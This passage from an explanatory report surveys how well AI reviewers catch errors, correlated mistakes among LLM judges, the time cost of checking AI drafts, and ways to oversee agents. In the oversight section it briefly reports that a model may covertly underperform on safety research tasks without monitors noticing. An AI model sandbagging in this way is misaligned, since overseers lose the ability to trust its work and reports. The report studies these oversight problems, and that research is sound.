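Research papers resemble long business reports more than clinical notes do, because they combine figures, sources and an argument. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. Some errors changed the text, and others deleted something important, such as the explanation of how the researchers calculated their main measure. An earlier set of errors had been too easy for the models.

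The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the statement that the paper reported all its measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing statement, because researchers who test many measures and report only the successful ones can make chance results look like discoveries.

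Litvak didn't measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the ones that didn't match a planted error were right. The 11 systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments, including duplicates, or about 39 for each planted error caught. The systems that caught the most errors also tended to comment the most, so some of their lead may come from flagging more things. An LLM judge decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

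The number of errors an AI reviewer reports can depend heavily on how strict its instructions are, so the number means little without the instructions. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the omission study, the same model reviewed 1,295 suspected errors in clinical notes twice. It confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject any doubtful finding, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction.

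Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) examined false positives in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They inserted 357 errors into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, and gave the AI reviewers clean copies as well. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general problems, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the results.

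The best of the 12 systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean papers were clearly false. This is a share of the flags rather than of the sound items, so it isn't comparable with a false alarm rate. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

The choice of model and prompt made a large difference. With a one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. Detailed instructions raised its detection rate in astrophysics from 28.8% to 61.0%. With the short request, it read the paper and replied without writing any programs to check the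 numbers.

Even with detailed instructions, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, and it caught 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, has to read the cited papers and caught 46.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models' training had covered more of that literature. A model's training won't have covered an office's private files, such as a supplier's quotation from last week. The system may therefore have to require a checking agent to open the quotation, rather than just give it access.

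These tests cover deliberately inserted errors, and real mistakes may be easier or harder to find. The models are also older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may catch more.

### Do AI reviewers share blind spots?

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence". In their model, the cost of an AI check falls as computing power grows, so more work appears affordable to verify. But if the AI checking a contract misunderstands the same clause as the AI that drafted it, the bad contract will pass and the firm will be more confident in it. Catalini and colleagues assume such shared errors are common but don't measure them.

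Litvak's results suggest that the overlap is only partial. If the weaker systems had caught only errors that the best one also caught, pooling them all would have found 71 errors instead of 93. But the systems weren't independent either. The chance that 11 independent systems would all miss a given error is the product of their individual miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

They would almost certainly have caught all 100. They missed seven, and the fact that all seven were omissions points to a shared weakness.

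Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors directly. They had LLM judges choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, then compared the choices with trusted labels. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much independent evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

judges whose errors are unrelated. For ten small models and prompts with a correlation of 0.21, this comes to about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

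To see what this means, suppose that two judges each make the wrong choice 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.08², or 0.64%, of the items. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%.

When one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, so their agreement is much less reassuring than it seems.

Using a second judge from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors within a company, but also more among accurate models in general. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Adding weaker models gave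 Hossain and colleagues more independent evidence, but the mixed group's majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from how the researchers combined the models. Litvak counted an error as caught if even one system mentioned it. Hossain and colleagues studied agreement between models, which looks like confirmation even when the models share a mistake. A firm can therefore gain a lot by collecting several models' objections and looking into each one, but it should be much less reassured when several models have no objections. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that if models share an error and make it consistently, their answers contain no contradiction that would reveal it.

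Using different methods may make checks more independent than using models from different companies. In the astrophysics papers, the citation and numerical errors caught by Skepthical and Claude Code overlapped hardly more than expected by chance, with a correlation of about 0.04. Skepthical read the cited papers, while Claude Code wrote its own programs to test the numbers. This evidence is only suggestive, because Skepthical also used models from three companies.

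None of these studies directly tests Catalini and colleagues' main concern, that a checker will miss the mistakes a similar model makes when it writes. The errors in the papers were deliberate edits. A better test would collect mistakes one model made in ordinary work, such as misreading a discount in a contract, and compare how often that model and others catch them.

### What remains open for slide decks and memos

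A checker can use a list of facts to tell whether a summary mentions the supplier's bankruptcy, but not whether a memo gives good advice. In *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish checking what an AI's sources say from checking how the AI reasons from them. For the slide deck that recommends a price cut, the list could include relevant events as well as figures. If the source files show that a competitor closed in March, a checker could confirm that the deck mentions the closure, but not that the deck gives it the right weight.

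The list would also leave out considerations that aren't in the source files. An expert could add them, but the list would then be a rubric, and a deck can satisfy a rubric without containing good advice.

LLM judges can give an overall opinion on office work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) used one to compare AI and human deliverables for GDPval tasks. They gave the judge the task, the source files and a rubric, but did not tell it which deliverable came from the AI. Its verdict matched human experts' on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. GDPval's own automated grader had matched experts 66% of the time, and experts had matched one another 71% of the time.

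On these figures, an LLM judge may be about as good as a second expert at predicting what an expert will prefer. But with only 32 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%. Zeinali and colleagues also found that three different LLM judges agreed with one another on 72–77% of comparisons. If the judges all tend to favor thorough-looking decks, they could agree for that reason even when the recommendation is poor.

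The planted-error tests can't resolve this, because Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out questions such as whether a paper is important or its experiments are adequate. Researchers could extend the method by replacing a sound recommendation in a deck with one that experts agree is bad, while keeping the figures intact. This would show whether AI reviewers notice clearly bad advice when all the numbers are right. It wouldn't help with recommendations that competent executives disagree about, because there would be no agreed answer to score the reviewers against.

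## Whether checking uses up the time that AI saves

In most trials of office writing, AI saved people about 10% to 40% of their time, even after counting the time they spent reading and editing its drafts. Clinicians who used AI to draft replies to patients often spent as much extra time reading the drafts as they saved on writing. Few trials counted the errors that remained in the finished work, so the true savings may be smaller.

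### The condition for a net saving

AI saves time overall only if the drafting time it saves exceeds the time people spend checking and repairing its work, plus the expected cost of the errors they miss. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this for a draft with at most one important error. The condition amounts to

*H* − *A* > *V* + *qsR* + *q*(1 − *s*)*c*

Here *H* is the time the task takes by hand, *A* is the time spent instructing the AI and waiting for it, and *V* is the time spent checking. The chance that the draft contains an error is *q*, and the chance that checking catches it is *s*. Repairing an error takes *R* minutes, and missing one adds *c* minutes of work later. If people also make mistakes when they work by hand, only the additional errors from using AI count.

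Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. A careful analyst compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. A hasty one reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The hasty analyst finishes 28 minutes sooner, but if the two wrong figures take longer than that to sort out later, the careful analyst has saved more time overall. If they take more than 84 minutes, the hasty analyst would have finished sooner without AI.

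For trials that report both time and errors, Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the number of extra errors per task. The result is the break-even cost of an error. In one trial that Lijo reanalyzes, researchers gave consultants a problem they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% got it right. The break-even cost is

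(37.7 − 26.2) / (0.845 − 0.600) ≈ 47 minutes.

Using AI on this problem therefore saved time overall only if somebody could find a wrong answer and undo its effects in less than 47 minutes, which is unlikely once a client has acted on the answer.

### How much checking is worth it?

Lijo tested how an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, decides how much to check. It reviewed briefs that gave three figures for each of three companies, and some contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time in the companies' filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost, and each error that reached the client counted as 10 hours lost.

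Looking up all nine figures costs 27 minutes and exposes any error. Looking up none costs 600 minutes whenever the brief is wrong, or 600*q* on average. The two costs are equal when

*q* = 27/600 = 4.5%.

If 10% of briefs contain an error, skipping the check loses an average of 60 minutes per brief, so a full check saves 33 minutes. If only 2% do, skipping it loses 12 minutes, and a full check wastes 15. The error rate above which a full check saves time also depends on how much time a missed error wastes. It would be 45% if a missed error wasted one hour, and 0.45% if it wasted a hundred.

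A reviewer can also check some of the figures. In the experiment, Claude caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the planted errors with 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups. Its single lookups found the error about twice as often as random ones would have, so it was fairly good at guessing which figure was wrong. Those detection rates imply the following average costs per brief, in minutes, including the damage from missed errors:

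| Lookups | Errors caught | Cost if 2% of briefs are wrong | Cost if 5% are wrong | Cost if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 32% | 11.2 | 23.4 | 43.8 |
| 3 | 48% | 15.2 | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 9 | 100% | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

By these estimates, the best policy is to check nothing when the error rate is below about 1.6%, one figure when it is between 1.6% and 5.9%, and all nine when it is higher. These cut-offs are approximate because each detection rate comes from only 25 faulty briefs. Catalini and colleagues' measurability gap leaves out partial checks, but here checking just one of the nine figures is sometimes best.

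Claude hardly ever chose a partial check. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it looked up either no figures or all nine in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it usually checked nothing. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more it always did. This departure from the best policy added little time. At 5%, a full check takes less than four minutes longer than a single lookup, and not checking takes about seven minutes longer.

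Wrong information about the error rate did much more damage. When Lijo told Claude that 3% of briefs were wrong, although 30% were, Claude made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with an error. Based on the time values in its instructions, Claude saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes. Lijo also told Claude to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews, Claude noted that the 3% figure was unverified and still checked nothing.

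The experiment used one AI model that knew what its mistakes would cost, so it isn't direct evidence about people. It also used a document with exactly nine things to check. A memo has no such list, so Lijo models checking it as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*). Here *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than a minute of expected damage, which gives a best checking time of

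*V\** = *κ* ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*).

If the error rate is below *q*†, any checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600 minutes. Then *q*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes, and if 1% do, for less than one minute. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts will still contain an error afterwards.

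In this search model, a more accurate AI makes the work faster but not more accurate, until the AI is good enough to use unchecked. More accurate drafts might not mean fewer errors for the reader, partly because reviewers may trust a better AI too much. But in the model, even a reviewer who judges the AI correctly would use the improvement to save time. Nobody has tested this prediction on people, and it depends on the assumed shape of the search.

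### The verification burden

People checking office work rarely know the numbers in these formulas. The cognitive engineer Karen Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy that checking takes. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), Feigh explains that a checker doesn't know whether the work contains an error, where it might be or what form it might take. Lijo's reviewer, by contrast, knew there was at most one error and that it could only be in one of nine places.

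Feigh divides the burden of checking into three parts. The cognitive part is deciding what to check, how to check it and when to stop. The time part grows when the checker finds an error, because each correction needs checking too. The motivational part is that someone may check for an hour, find nothing wrong and have nothing to show for the effort, unlike someone who spent the hour writing.

Research on memory suggests another reason checking can be slow. Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced much better than what they had only read. An analyst who built a forecast by hand probably remembers which figure was a guess, while one who receives the forecast from an AI has to find out.

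Feigh doesn't argue that the burden always cancels out the savings, and acknowledges that the research doesn't establish a universal "tax" on AI use. The best-known study in which AI slowed people down is METR's trial with experienced software developers, who took 19% longer with early-2025 tools. Lijo reran the analysis and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method. With a stricter method for small samples, the 19% estimate is barely compatible with no slowdown. The trial covered only 16 developers, and today's tools are much better.

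The result is still a strong reason to trust measured times over people's own estimates. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, but their estimates were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

### Replies to patients

Replies to patients are useful evidence because hospital software records how long clinicians spend on each message. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* studied clinicians who received AI drafts in a hospital where the working language isn't English. They used the draft as a starting point 58% of the time, and those who kept much of it wrote their replies faster. But they spent longer reading before they acted, so their total time in the inbox stayed about the same.

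*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a similar result from 10,679 replies in primary care. Clinicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, replied no faster and sent longer messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports inconsistent objective time savings across 35 studies of such drafts, though many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their workload.

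*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, examines why the drafts might save so little time. The team collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, used nearly all of them for training, and tested models on sets of 100 to 300 messages. A judge model compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have had to add or delete. The best models would have reduced editing by 25–26%. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included about 43% of what the clinician wrote, but only about 20% of its draft matched the clinician's reply.

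The low scores don't necessarily mean the drafts were bad. When Seegmiller and colleagues used another clinician's reply as the draft, it reduced editing by only 24%. Competent clinicians answer the same message differently, and a clinician might be happy to send a draft that differs from what they would have written. The study also can't show whether the drafts save time, because it predicted edits rather than measuring minutes. A clinician might need a minute to see that five sentences are irrelevant, then delete them in seconds.

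Some of the drafts had a more serious problem, which was that they failed to ask about symptoms. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special training or instructions did so in 2%. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medication who reported persistent nausea. The AI's draft suggested changes to her diet, but her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Rewording such a draft doesn't fix it, so the clinician has to start again after spending time reading it.

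Even a good draft may not save much time if the person who signs it has to check everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the text in AI-drafted reports but didn't report significant time savings. The paper attributes this to the physicians' responsibility for the whole report, which meant they also had to verify the 92% they left unchanged. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the study included only three physicians and didn't time their work.

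### Trials that found net savings

Trials of office writing have been more favorable. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, reports that people finished professional writing tasks such as reports and delicate emails about 40% faster with ChatGPT. Law students with GPT-4 finished realistic tasks, including a contract and a client memo, 22% faster on average. These times include whatever checking the participants chose to do, which wasn't always much. In the ChatGPT trial, most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and spent an average of three minutes editing.

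Independent evaluators still graded the ChatGPT-assisted work 18% higher, according to Lijo's summary of the trial. Light editing therefore seems to have been enough to satisfy the evaluators on those tasks, though their grades don't show whether the figures in a report match the company's records.

AI saves less time when people have a reason to improve on its draft. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), researchers rewarded participants for original or technically good writing. Those with an AI assistant wrote for an average of 18.6 minutes and those without it for 20.6, a saving of about 10%. The researchers suggest that the rewards led participants to rely less on the AI, and that reading and revising its text took effort.

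Draft quality matters even more. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) timed beginners who wrote audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what a video shows. They took about 38 minutes from scratch, 30 minutes with a draft from a basic AI system (a saving of about 22%) and 14 minutes with a draft from a better one (about 64%). This suggests that trials with older models may understate how much time current ones can save.

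AI can also save time on reading. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) compared workers who had a license for Microsoft's AI assistant with a control group who spent 2.8 hours a week reading email. License holders spent 12 minutes less a week, and those who used the assistant saved over half an hour. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians who received AI summaries of patients' records cut their reading from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds. That study had no comparison group, so something else could explain the 18 seconds.

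Logs like these don't show what readers missed. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which also used Microsoft's data, notes that its researchers couldn't see the content of anyone's work. If a summary leaves out the one email that mentions a deadline, the log shows only that the reader finished sooner.

Two British government departments tested Copilot with weaker methods. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved an average of 19 minutes a day, an estimate based largely on surveys. At the Department for Business and Trade, staff kept diaries. They made slides over seven minutes faster with Copilot, but the slides were worse and needed corrections, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. The department found no evidence of higher productivity.

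### How review limits the speedup

Reviewing every deliverable puts a ceiling on how much time AI can save, however fast it writes. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure counts only the model's time. Lijo used GDPval's own averages to include the expert's. A task took an expert 404 minutes by hand, GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and grading, which stands in for review, took 109. If every draft were good enough to use, the expert would be

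404 / (4.5 + 109) ≈ 3.6 times as fast.

Experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human version only 39% of the time. If an expert redid the other 61% from scratch, the speedup would be

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.1.

The true figure for GPT-5 is probably in between, because many of the losing drafts were usable or needed only small repairs. Newer models produce fewer bad drafts. With a redo rate of 10%, the same formula gives a speedup of 2.6, and review would take 109 of the remaining 154 minutes. Faster review would then save much more time than better drafts.

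### When light checking makes sense

For many office tasks, the best way to save time is to check less. Suppose it takes three minutes to check an internal notice against the room-booking system, and a mistake would waste 15 minutes of somebody's time. If the check catches every mistake, it saves time only when more than 20% of notices contain one. A three-minute check on a figure in a loan application, where a mistake wastes ten hours, saves time when more than 0.5% of the figures are wrong.

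In one case in Lijo's experiment, checking was a waste. A small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own. The reviewer, which had no information about Haiku's record, looked up every figure in 20 of them and corrected nothing. Using Haiku with the reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger Sonnet model write the briefs alone.

A firm has to check some briefs before it can know that checking is a waste of time. After 67 briefs in a row without an error, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 4.5% threshold, as long as the briefs are independent examples of the same kind of work. To show that the rate is below 0.85%, it would need 352 in a row without an error. These numbers are manageable for a weekly sales report that many branches produce.

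In Lijo's search model, checking too much is safer than checking too little if errors may be common. With the same inputs as before and a true error rate above about 8.5%, a reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft. One who believes it is ten times the true value never loses more than about seven minutes. But if only 2% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer who underestimates the rate loses 2.5 minutes, because only about four minutes of checking were worthwhile.

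### How work moves from sender to recipient

Light checking can make sense for the person who sends the work but not for the firm. Suppose a manager skips the one-hour check of a two-page summary and sends it to six colleagues. If each spends 15 minutes checking the parts they need, the manager saves 60 minutes and the colleagues spend a total of 90. They may also check more slowly than the manager would have, because they have to find the 40-page report that the manager already had open. If none of them checks, they save that time but may act on the summary's mistakes. A trial that times only the manager would record a saving whether or not the colleagues check.

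In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 survey respondents (18.9%) described work moving to recipients in this way. Some had to verify claims that the sender hadn't checked, and others had to find the point among unnecessary text. One particularly disliked documents with a note asking the reader to verify AI-generated content, because the reader then had to do the sender's job. Respondents also said that this made them suspicious of the sender's later work.

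The best-known estimate of these costs comes from BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork*. In September 2025, BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. About 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated that each incident took about two hours to deal with. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 people. BetterUp sells a platform for developing employees' skills, which it presents as part of the solution.

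These are recipients' recollections, and recipients may not know whether a colleague used AI. AI also accounts for only part of the two hours. A BetterUp researcher told AB magazine that an incident takes about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender hadn't used AI. If the $186 reflects the full 1 hour and 56 minutes, the extra cost is only about $32 a month, or roughly $1.5 million a year for the same company. Employees were writing poor memos and slide decks long before AI, as Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out.

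Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports a survey of 6,000 people in the US, Britain and Australia who work mostly on computers. Glean, which ran the survey through its own research institute, sells AI software that draws on a company's internal data. Respondents said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week "botsitting". Glean's term covers checking and correcting AI's work, but also giving it background information and switching between tools. Glean attributes the lost time mainly to AI tools' lack of context about the company, which is the problem its product addresses.

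Glean's announcement doesn't say whether respondents had already deducted the 6.4 hours of botsitting from the 11 hours they reported saving, so the reported net saving could be either 11 or 4.6 hours a week. The reports may also be wrong, since the developers in METR's trial couldn't tell whether AI had saved them time. In Glean's survey, 69% of AI users admitted to delivering AI-generated work that they hadn't verified, didn't fully understand or couldn't confidently stand behind. Their colleagues may therefore have later spent some of the time that these users reported saving.

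## How to oversee work that cannot be fully verified

When a manager signs an agent's report, readers know whom to hold responsible for a mistake, but they learn little about whether the report contains one. The signer can check the statements in the report, but finding an omission requires going back to the source files, and the signature doesn't show whether anyone did that.

A written policy requiring verification isn't enough. Williams describes a 2026 US case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents with invented content. The policy didn't specify how much checking that tool and that task needed.

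### Linking each statement to its source

An agent can link each sentence it writes to its source passage. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that does this for summaries of several documents. The system extracts claims from the documents, records where each one appears, and groups the claims that match. It then chooses which groups to include and writes each sentence from them. It keeps the locations attached throughout, so a reader can trace every sentence to at least one short passage.

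The passage may not support the sentence, though. Suppose a supplier promises in a quotation to ship desks on 14 March, and an email mentions delivery on 14 March. If the system treats these as the same claim, the summary may list 14 March as the delivery date and link to the passage about shipping. A reader who opens the link can spot the difference in seconds.

People seem to find it useful when AI answers link to the exact source passages. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked AI answers about documents such as police reports and financial filings. They judged that the passages from the paper's system contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, far more often than passages from a search-style tool. Without passages, they often used keyword searches instead. The study did not measure how many errors they caught.

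Links to sources can also make people trust work more than they should. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, and less when they checked the citations. A firm that adds links therefore needs someone to check the sources.

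Links from sentences to their sources don't reveal a missing fact, because no sentence mentions it. Software could partly make up for this by listing the source pages that no sentence cites. For the 40-page report in the earlier example, that list would include page 31, where the supplier's bankruptcy appears, but probably also many unimportant pages.

### Examining how the agent worked

A record of the files an agent opened and the searches it ran can reveal problems that aren't visible in the finished document. If the agent opened only six of seven regional reports, its summary can't be complete, and a program can detect this without judging the summary.

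People do much worse when they read such a record looking for anything that might be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

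The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its process and the most with a summary organized around the task's requirements. A final design, which listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When people using this design missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

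*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Records of an agent's work are therefore most useful for answering specific questions, such as whether it opened the latest price list. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that a model may also do worse work without disclosing it, and that monitors can miss this.

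Williams mentions a New York judge who concluded that draft histories, prompt logs and similar records are the only evidence courts currently have about AI-assisted work. But Williams warns that legal institutions are substituting procedures, such as training and checklists, for evidence about how often AI tools fail. A log may show that a lawyer spent an hour reviewing a filing, but not what share of the errors an hour of review catches.

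### Auditing the work and its reviewers

A firm can estimate how often omissions go undetected by redoing a random sample of the work. The US food assistance program SNAP does this for benefit payments, as Chohlas-Wood (2026) describes in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. Each month, state officials draw a random sample of households. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information, so they can find income missing from the files.

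A colleague could read the source reports without seeing the agent's summary and list what the summary should contain. Comparing this list with the summary would reveal omissions that both the agent and its usual reviewer had missed. This takes about as long as writing the summary, so a firm can do it only occasionally, for a sample of summaries. The firm can use the sample to estimate how common omissions are, but it won't find those in summaries it didn't check.

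To measure the reviewers themselves, Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest planting known errors in work that somebody has already verified. They combine the reviewer's detection and false alarm rates in a standard measure of sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound items scores about 1.9. One who catches 80% but wrongly flags 30% scores about 1.4. The second reviewer catches more errors but is worse at telling errors from sound items.

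Such tests need many examples. Even if each of these two reviewers checks 100 faulty and 100 sound items, the difference between them could be luck. The results also apply only to the kinds of error in the test. A reviewer who catches every transposed digit may still miss every omission, so some test items should be missing an important fact.

Reviewers' skills may also fade if they rely on an automated checker. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancerous. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes could explain the decline, but the finding supports having reviewers regularly do some work unaided. US nuclear regulators already require something similar of reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts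 every three months to keep an active license.

### Delegating by stakes and reversibility

A firm can also decide how much an agent may do alone according to how much harm a mistake would cause and how easily somebody could undo it:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Internal notice about a meeting room: the agent sends it, and colleagues report mistakes | Newsletter to all customers: a person reads it before it goes out |
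| Serious harm | Draft budget: the agent writes it, and a manager checks the figures before anyone uses them | Payment to a new supplier: a person approves it after reading the contract and invoice |

The agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied works partly this way, since it must get the user's approval before taking an irreversible action. Firms also seem to commonly limit how many steps an agent takes on its own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This figure doesn't show how much harm such limits prevent.

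Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds an AI's work expensive to verify. The lawyer can decline the task, do it without AI, or use AI only for the parts that are easy to check. The lawyer can also verify everything at full cost, or verify what is practical and accept the remaining risk.

The stakes are hard to recognize in advance. An executive may cancel a project after reading a summary that seemed harmless because anyone could correct it. Approvals can also become a formality if a manager has to give fifty a day.

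Within a class of risky work, reviewers can start with the items most likely to contain errors. Chohlas-Wood simulated reviews of SNAP cases before payment. Choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as using both the score and AI flags for specific problems. The simulation assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and miss all the others. No state has yet shown that a real system can match this.

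### Limiting volume without judging content

Naito proposes a "content-judgment bypass" for institutions that take submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and academic journals. Reviewers may not have time to read everything that AI helps people submit, so Naito's rules control how much work reaches them without assessing whether it is correct.

The proposal first scores each submission by features a program can count. If *xᵢ* is a feature divided by its usual value in the field, and *wᵢ* is its weight, the score is

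*S* = the product of max(1, *xᵢ*)^*wᵢ* over all features.

With weights of 1, a patent application with twice the usual length, three times the usual references and half the usual claims scores 2 × 3 × 1, or 6. The institution also caps the hours its reviewers work on submissions each week. Applicants who exceed the score threshold or their personal quota must give up time, for example by waiting several hours at an office that checks their identity.

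Naito offers the waiting rule to show that such a burden is possible, but doesn't recommend it as it stands because it would be hard on people with disabilities and those who live far away. The evidence for the whole scheme is a simulation with assumed inputs. Under the scheme, reviewers were overwhelmed a median of three years later than with only hiring and training more reviewers. Most of this advantage disappeared if applicants learned to evade the score within about six years.

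They may well learn faster. When the European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A short, simple submission can also be false, and the score wouldn't reveal it.

A firm doesn't need most of this, because it controls how many reports its own staff send, but the cap on review time is still useful. If a manager has five hours a week for review and a proper review takes 30 minutes, the firm can accept ten reports and make the eleventh wait. Without a cap, the manager might sign off on twenty reports after only 15 minutes on each. Since a firm can profit from unchecked work that harms others, the person who sets the cap shouldn't be the one who benefits from more output.

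### Helping people judge work beyond their own ability

AI safety researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem they call scalable oversight. One approach is to have a second model criticize the work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the results as promising but mixed. An AI critic called CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

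Another approach is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that false arguments are easier to expose than to defend. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 68 people, half of whom were skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, then questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser, and judged again. The researchers assigned the single adviser to argue for the right answer half of the time.

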